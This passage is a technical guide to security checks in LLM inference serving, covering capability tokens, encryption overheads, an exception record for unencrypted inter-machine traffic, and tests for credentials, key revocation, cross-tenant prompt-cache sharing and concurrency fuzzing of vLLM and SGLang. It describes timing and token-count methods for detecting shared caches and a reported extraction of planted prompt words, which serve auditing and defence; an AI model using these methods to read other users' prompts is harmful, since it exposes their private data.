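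A capability's signature has to cover the tenant, the object, the action and the expiry time, or its holder could change the part left out. PayPal's gateway accepts similar signed tokens from internal platforms that act for their users. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that such a token never outlives the login it came from, so a platform can't extend a user's access by requesting new ones. Like other signed tokens, a capability needs to expire soon because the gateway can't easily revoke it. Anyone who steals one can use it unless it names the machine allowed to present it.

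A capability suits the transfer of a KV cache because the transfer happens only once per request. Verifying one at each of 160 exchanges per token would bring back the overhead that the shortcut was meant to avoid. One identity check per connection is a better fit for those exchanges.

Hardware can perform some checks with almost no slowdown. In confidential mode, a firewall inside the GPU controls access to its memory, so the GPU doesn't have to encrypt every byte it stores. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 in this mode ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. For the links between GPUs, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. Between machines, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) proposes encrypting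 RDMA traffic in a programmable network switch, because the standard method, IPsec, is too slow for RDMA.

Poorly optimized software can make encryption look too slow to use. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that encrypting a KV cache with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as prefill. Its proposed alternative, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices, took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte. But the AES test was a deliberate worst case without custom GPU code. Asad and Grunseid give a limit of 13.9 gigabytes a second for one processor core with built-in AES instructions, or about 72 milliseconds per gigabyte. That may still be too slow for some services, but it is about 42 times faster than the worst-case result, which an operator might have used to reject encryption.

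Batching spreads the fixed part of a check over several requests. If asking the policy engine takes $f$ milliseconds and evaluating each request takes another $v$, a batch of $n$ requests needs

$$\frac{f}{n}+v$$

milliseconds per request. With $f=2$, $v=0.01$ and 32 requests, that is 0.07 milliseconds instead of 2.01. The engine still has to compare every request with its own tenant's permissions, because a single approval for the whole batch could let one tenant use another's. Collecting a batch also takes time, so this works best where the scheduler already forms one.

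Asad and Grunseid measured the same saving in confidential inference. They recorded the roughly 180 commands of a simulated decoding step as one group, called a CUDA graph, and sent them together. Confidential mode made the step 141% slower when the commands were sent separately, but only 4% slower when they were sent as a group.

Separating tenants removes the need for some checks. If the law firm has a whole machine, no other tenant's blocks are in its cache, and the provider only has to check who may reach the machine. The drawback is idle hardware. On Yin and Wang's B300 server, a confidential tenant could have only one, two, four or eight GPUs. A tenant that needed five would have to take eight and leave 37.5% of them unused, a larger loss than most of the slowdowns in the table.

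### Whether to allow exceptions at all

A strict reading of complete mediation allows no exceptions. The best argument for it is that exceptions stay in place after the assumptions behind them stop being true, as happened in Java's class library.

New hardware can change whether a shortcut is worth keeping, as happened with unencrypted links between GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) attributes the lack of encryption on Hopper's links to "performance considerations", though this motive is inferred. Hopper's confidential mode for several GPUs gives the whole group to one tenant, so the links between them are private to that tenant. Blackwell lets several confidential tenants share the switches that connect the GPUs. Unencrypted links would be much riskier there, and NVIDIA added encryption.

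The performance gain from a shortcut can also disappear. A team that left confidential mode off in 2026 because it cut SGLang's throughput by 39% might still have it off after an update removed nearly all of that loss. Someone also has to remember and review every exception, and benchmarks don't measure that work.

Some shortcuts may be worth keeping because a check inside an enforced boundary may protect very little. For example, data inside a confidential GPU is unencrypted, but the hardware firewall keeps outsiders from reaching it. Encrypting it again at every step would slow the model without stopping anyone the firewall doesn't already stop. A rule that slows the system too much can also reduce security. Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would choose to do without confidential mode if it halved throughput.

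The two positions differ more on the facts of a given system than on principle. One such fact is whether the boundary is enforced, so that a stranger's attempt to connect to the internal network fails. If the attempt succeeds and only breaks a written policy, the exception relies on good behaviour. It also matters whether somebody can add a machine, tenant or tool inside the boundary without the exception's owner finding out. Even hardware boundaries are open to some dispute. Yin and Wang point out that tenants on a B300 server have to trust the provider to configure the links between GPUs, because they can't verify the software that does it.

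The measurements give little reason to skip checks made once per request, because a few milliseconds at the gateway rarely matter. Skipping a check is easier to defend for exchanges that happen many times per token, provided that one principal controls every machine inside the boundary and the team has already tried a faster check.

### A one-page exception record

A team that keeps a shortcut should write down why, somewhere the next engineer will see it. The record below covers PyTorch Distributed's unauthenticated, unencrypted traffic between two machines. The team and dates are invented, and the gain is the 3.2 milliseconds assumed in the example above. A real record would need the team's own figure.

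Something has to enforce the expiry date. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, PayPal's gateway automatically ends temporary increases in users' allowances and doesn't let administrators approve their own requests. For an exception, the deployment software could block the next release once the record has expired. That would force a decision without stopping a service that customers are using.

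| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Two inference machines exchange tensors and commands through PyTorch Distributed without authentication or encryption. |
| Check skipped | Whether the connecting machine belongs to the cluster and may send the command. |
| Owner | Head of the inference team. The security team approves renewals. |
| Reason | PyTorch's developers cite performance, and PyTorch has no setting that adds the check. |
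| Measured gain | 3.2 milliseconds per token, or 21%, against an encrypted link. Model with 80 layers, 500-token answers, normal daytime load. |
| Assumption | Only these two machines can reach the ports, and both run only the provider's own engine. |
| Compensating control | A separate network for the two machines, with a firewall that blocks every other host. No monitoring tools, build servers or model-written code on that network. |
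| Test | Every night and after each upgrade, try to connect from a machine outside the pair. Alert the owner if any connection succeeds. |
| Expiry date | 7 January 2027, or earlier if the team changes the GPUs, engine or network, or adds a machine. |
| At expiry | Measure again with the current software. Switch to an encrypted link unless the gain still justifies the exception. |

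## Testing that the checks hold under load

The nightly connection test in the exception record covers only one shortcut. Teams also need to test the checks they keep, because ordinary tests don't reveal a missing check. In an ordinary test, a developer sends one valid request with a valid key by the documented route and compares the answer with the expected one. A service would pass this test even if it had no key check, accepted revoked keys, or shared its prompt cache among all its customers.

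Traditional security tools also tend to evaluate one request at a time, so they miss failures that occur only when several users send requests at once, according to Brachfeld's (2026) account of research at the University of Maryland. Operators can't rely on researchers to have done this testing. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluated attacks.

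The four tests below use accounts that the tester controls. Like the inventory's requests, they should run on a copy of the system. Each test also needs a control request that should succeed, because otherwise a service that refuses everyone would pass.

### Requests with missing or wrong credentials

The first test extends the one in the route inventory:

1. Send each route a correct request with the right key, and confirm that it works.
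2. Repeat that request with each of the inventory's wrong credentials: no key, an invalid key and, on administrators' routes, an ordinary customer's key.
3. If the route reaches something a tenant owns, such as a stored response or a request in progress, create that object as one tenant and ask for it with another tenant's valid key.
4. Log in as the owner and confirm that the object is unchanged.

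The last step catches a server that carries out an action and then returns a refusal. Testing 40 routes with five requests each takes 200 requests, few enough to run before every release.

The service passes if it answers requests without a key only on the routes listed as public and refuses every other wrong combination. Its refusal for another tenant's object should look the same as its reply for an object that doesn't exist. Otherwise the law firm's competitor could find out which response numbers are in use.

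Most false alarms come from reading only the status code. For example, a proxy may return a login page with a success code, so the tester has to check the content too. A false pass is more dangerous. Many servers check a request's format before its key, so a badly formed request gets an error even from a route with no key check. The tester can avoid this by reusing the request from step 1 and changing only the key.

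The test should run again with the key database slowed down or disconnected. The gateway may then switch to fallback code that rarely runs, and that code has to refuse the same requests.

When a gateway forwards customers' requests to commercial model providers, the tester needs to run the wrong-tenant test on every request format the gateway accepts, and to force at least one retry. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in two such gateways. In Sub2API, the adapter for Grok models gave each customer a separate cache label, but the general adapter for OpenAI's format forwarded whatever label the caller had supplied, so one customer's request could reuse another's cached prompt. In NewAPI, a retry could cross a separation that the operator had built from priority levels.

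### Revoking a key under load

A revocation drill measures how long a withdrawn key keeps working. It needs two keys, one to revoke and one as the control:

1. Send requests with both keys to every replica of the gateway until each replica has stored the result of its key check.
2. Start a long streaming answer with the first key.
3. Revoke that key and note the time.
4. Keep sending requests with both keys for at least twice the promised limit, and record when the last accepted request reached each replica.

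The gateway passes if no replica accepts a request that arrives after the promised limit, the long answer ends within its own limit, and the control key works throughout.

A false alarm typically comes from a request that the gateway accepted before the key was revoked and finished afterwards. If answers take 20 seconds, a log of completed requests will show successes for 20 seconds after the revocation, even if the gateway starts rejecting the key at once. The tester should therefore compare each request's arrival time with the revocation time, using the same clock for both.

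The control key guards against a false pass, because an overloaded gateway may refuse both keys. Skipping step 1 can also cause a false pass. A replica that has never received the key has no stored result for it, so it looks the key up and rejects it immediately.

A single drill may miss the longest delay. Suppose each of $n$ replicas keeps a result for a fixed TTL and that the time left at revocation is random. The chance that $k$ drills show at least one delay longer than a fraction $f$ of the TTL is

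$$1-f^{\,nk}$$

With 10 replicas and a TTL of 60 seconds, one drill has a 65% chance of showing a delay longer than 54 seconds. With five drills, the chance that at least one shows such a delay is 99.5%. Each replica also has to receive frequent requests, because at two requests a second the measured delay can be up to half a second shorter than the true one.

Another drill should block the invalidation messages to one replica and check that the replica rejects the key when the stored result expires. With a backup limit of seven days, like Portkey's, this drill would take a week, which is a practical reason to choose a shorter limit.

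### Auditing cache sharing by timing

The third test looks for a prompt cache that customers share. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed it for commercial services whose internal systems they couldn't see. They compared the response times of two kinds of request:

- For a miss, an account sends a prompt that nobody has sent before.
- For a possible hit, one account sends a new prompt, and a second account then sends a prompt that begins with the same text.

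Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens by accident is below $10^{-25}$. In the main tests, the second account's prompt matched only the first 95% of the earlier one. The team limited each answer to one token, so the total response time equalled the time to first token. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so temporary network congestion would affect both kinds alike.

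They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If $F(t)$ is the share of answers that arrived within time $t$, the test finds the largest gap

$$D=\max_t\big(F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

Without caching, both kinds of request are misses and $D$ should be small. For 250 timings of each kind, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is roughly

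$$p\approx e^{-250D^2}$$

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if $p$ was below $10^{-8}$, which requires a gap of about 0.27, such as 70% of the possible hits arriving within 300 milliseconds compared with 43% of the misses. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test on the same service.

The team first checked whether a service cached repeated prompts from one user. If it did, they tested two users in the same organisation and then two in different organisations. Some tests sent the first prompt 25 times, in case the provider had several servers with separate caches. Such a test needed

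$$250\times(25+1+1)\times5{,}000\approx 34\ \text{million}$$

prompt tokens, and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven shared a cache between customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. The team told the providers in October and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five then made changes, so the list describes the services as they were in 2024.

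A timing audit can also miss a working cache. Gu and colleagues found no significant timing difference on DeepSeek's service, even though its reported counts of tokens read from the cache confirmed hits. They could tell from those counts that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding services, they detected cache sharing only when they sent the first prompt 25 times.

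### Later audits of providers and gateways

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) used the same threshold to test OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found no sharing between accounts that contacted these providers directly, but found it at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials for every customer, so all customers appeared to each provider as a single organisation. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied a separate provider key.

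Fahey's data show both kinds of error that a timing test can make. In a test of Groq with one account, cached answers took an average of 0.766 seconds and uncached ones took 0.460. The difference was significant, but a faster cache can't explain it, because the cached answers were slower. Gu and colleagues' one-sided test avoids this mistake by counting a difference only if the possible cache hits are faster. In a test of Groq with two accounts, $p$ was 0.008, which would count as a leak at the usual scientific threshold of 0.05, although no token counts supported it.

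The timings also missed real cache sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter, 4.8% of the requests to OpenAI from a second account reported cached tokens. Even if all of those answers had been clearly fast, the gap $D$ would have been only about 0.048. Detecting that gap at a threshold of $10^{-8}$ would take about 8,000 timings of each kind instead of 250.

Token counts allow a much shorter test. Sun and colleagues used four requests, in which one customer sends a long random prompt, a second customer sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. The service reports the number of cached tokens for each:

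| Cached tokens in the four replies | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, 1,408, 1,408, 0 | The second customer read the first customer's cache entry |
| 0, 0, 1,408, 0 | The cache works, and the two customers are separate |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Inconclusive, because the cache may not have stored the prompt |

The third request is the control. Without it, a tester would mistake a cache that failed to store anything for one that kept customers' data separate.

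Sun and colleagues ran this test on five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer's request read another's cache entry, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The team also selected 28 popular OpenRouter models from rankings for late July and 1 August 2026. Twelve showed sharing between accounts, one didn't on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the team left four untested. These models don't represent all of OpenRouter's traffic, and the test used only one pair of accounts.

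Sun and colleagues attribute the shared credentials, rather than to speed, to the gateways' default settings and the limited number of separate caches a gateway can get from a provider. Anthropic, for instance, allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more customers than that has to have some of them share a workspace.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. Sun and colleagues succeeded on one production route, recovering eight words in a row that they had planted. Each word was one of four known options, which made the task much easier than recovering the law firm's contract, but the result shows that extraction can work outside a laboratory.

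An operator should measure response times and, where the service reports them, cached token counts. The service passes if requests from the same tenant show caching and requests from a second tenant show neither cached tokens nor faster answers. If the same-tenant requests show no caching, the test is inconclusive. Unlike the other tests, this one should be run when the service is quiet, because heavy load can hide cache hits.

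### Sending overlapping requests

The last test looks for failures that occur only when there are several requests at once. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference engines. A fuzzer generates large numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF alters a timed trace, a list of what each client does and when, whereas most fuzzers alter one file or message at a time.

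In a short trace, one client might send a long prompt, then 40 milliseconds later a second client sends a prompt with the same opening, and the first client cancels. GRIEF shifts the timings, adds or removes events, and joins pieces of different traces. It keeps the traces that put the engine under unusual pressure and modifies them further. Requests with the same label always carry the same prompt, so if an answer changes, the prompt text isn't the cause.

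After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, a sharp rise in time to first token, corrupted answers, and cache memory that the engine hasn't released. If the engine reports its KV cache use, GRIEF also checks for blocks that the wrong request has reused.

A changed answer isn't always a fault. An engine processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the GPU rounds its calculations. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer then differs too. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace under controlled conditions with random choice switched off. It finds the first token that differs and compares the two candidates' log-probabilities in the replay:

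$$\Delta=\log P(\text{replayed token})-\log P(\text{original token})$$

GRIEF dismisses a case if the original token is among the most likely ones in the replay and $\Delta$ is small. With probabilities of 0.49 and 0.47, $\Delta$ is about 0.04, and rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.0001, $\Delta$ is about 9.2, and rounding is a poor explanation.

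### What GRIEF found in vLLM and SGLang

GRIEF's developers ran it for eight hours on each engine with a very small model. Their May 2026 paper reports 15 findings. The engines' developers had confirmed 10 of them, and two had CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown adds up to only 13: seven isolation failures, four slowdowns, and two crashes or hangs. In July, Brachfeld reported 16 findings, with 10 confirmed and four assigned CVE numbers, and said the study was still under review. These totals are worth checking against the newest version before citing them.

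The isolation failures matter most for access checks. To study one of them in vLLM, the team gave a model school arithmetic problems under three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother has 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model consistently answered 87 when the problem ran alone. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model consistently left out the 24 and answered 63. The server reported no error, and the wrong answer read as fluently as the right one.

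GRIEF's developers attribute the wrong answers to cached state that the engine reused from another request. However, GCVE (2026) marks the flaw's record, CVE-2026-7141, as disputed and quotes an outside party who thinks ordinary batching and rounding could explain the changed answers. It adds that a proposed patch didn't fix the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still lists the flaw as disputed.

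The experiments only partly support the developers' explanation. Answers stayed correct next to a normal request, which suggests that sharing a batch isn't enough to cause the fault, but the triggering request may have produced batches of a different shape. When the team replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the wrong answers were identical, so the prompt's content wasn't passing into them. Either stale cache data or rounding could produce that result. The log-probability gap at the first changed token would distinguish these causes better than the final answer does, since rounding can only reverse a choice between tokens with similar probabilities.

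Brachfeld also reports a more serious failure, in which one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Rounding couldn't cause that.

A single client caused the worst slowdown by sending valid requests to vLLM one at a time while eight other clients were using it normally. GRIEF's developers report that the other clients' time to first token rose 1,361-fold, but the medians they print, 12.1 milliseconds before the interference and 18.8 seconds during it, give a rise of about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the problem, because only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token during the 47 minutes of interference. Service returned to normal when the interfering client stopped sending requests.

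The bottleneck was the processor, not the GPU. The interfering requests added CPU work, and the operating system kept suspending the loop that drives the engine for everyone. A limit on each customer's concurrent requests wouldn't have helped, since this client sent only one at a time.

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The trace that triggered it contained 53 events, and every request was valid. Requests for different LoRA adapters arrived together while memory was nearly full, and the scheduler's record of active adapters stopped matching the adapters it had loaded. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server's logs showed mostly normal work until just before the crash, so an engineer without the trace would have had little evidence of the cause.

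Nothing in the paper suggests that the engines' developers left out isolation checks for speed, and these failures look like programming errors.

### Running the overlap test

An operator can run GRIEF or build a simpler version from the service's own traffic patterns:

1. Choose prompts with known answers, put a different random marker in each test tenant's prompts, and record the answers when each prompt runs alone with random choice switched off.
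2. Send the prompts again in overlapping traffic that includes long prompts, cancellations, dropped connections and any adapters the service offers.
3. Replay every trace that changed an answer, and compare log-probabilities at the first difference.
4. On vLLM, replay it again with VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT set to 1, which is meant to keep answers the same however the engine groups the requests.

The service passes if it doesn't crash or stall, no tenant receives another tenant's marker, and no changed answer fails the log-probability check. The KV cache should also return to its starting size, and other tenants' time to first token should stay within a limit the team set beforehand.

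False alarms usually come from rounding. If a changed answer returns to normal in step 4, rounding is probably the cause, though the setting used in that step also changes which GPU routines run and might hide a real fault. A marker in the wrong tenant's answer is a failure even if it happens only once, and there is no need to rule out rounding first.

### What a pass leaves open

The tests cover only the routes in the inventory and the traffic the tester thought to send. GRIEF's developers likewise say that their tool can find faults but can't prove that there are none.

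If none of $N$ independent trials fails, the true failure rate is below roughly $3/N$, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 trials without a failure, that limit is 0.03%. A service that handles 100 requests a second could stay under it and still have about 2,600 failures a day. Real traffic may also contain combinations that the trials lacked, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

All four tests use the service as an ordinary client would, so they don't show what an attacker could do from a compromised machine inside the cluster, or whether a GPU leaves one program's data in memory for the next. Those risks need the connection tests and hardware settings described earlier. The results of a cache audit of an outside provider apply only to the route, model and accounts tested, on the day of the test.

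The tests differ greatly in how long they take, so they need different schedules:

| Test | Repeat after | At least |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credentials | Every release, new plugin or change to the proxy | Daily |
| Revocation drill | Changes to the gateway, its caches or the number of replicas | Monthly |
| Cache sharing | Changes to the engine, cache settings, gateway or outside provider | Monthly |
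| Overlapping requests | Changes to the engine, GPU type, adapters or scheduler settings | Quarterly |

These intervals are starting points. A team that upgrades its engine every two weeks will run the overlap test far more often than once a quarter, and can run it overnight before each upgrade reaches customers. Any failure a test finds should become a permanent test case. For an overlap failure, the team has to save the whole timed trace, because the last request before a crash may not have caused it.
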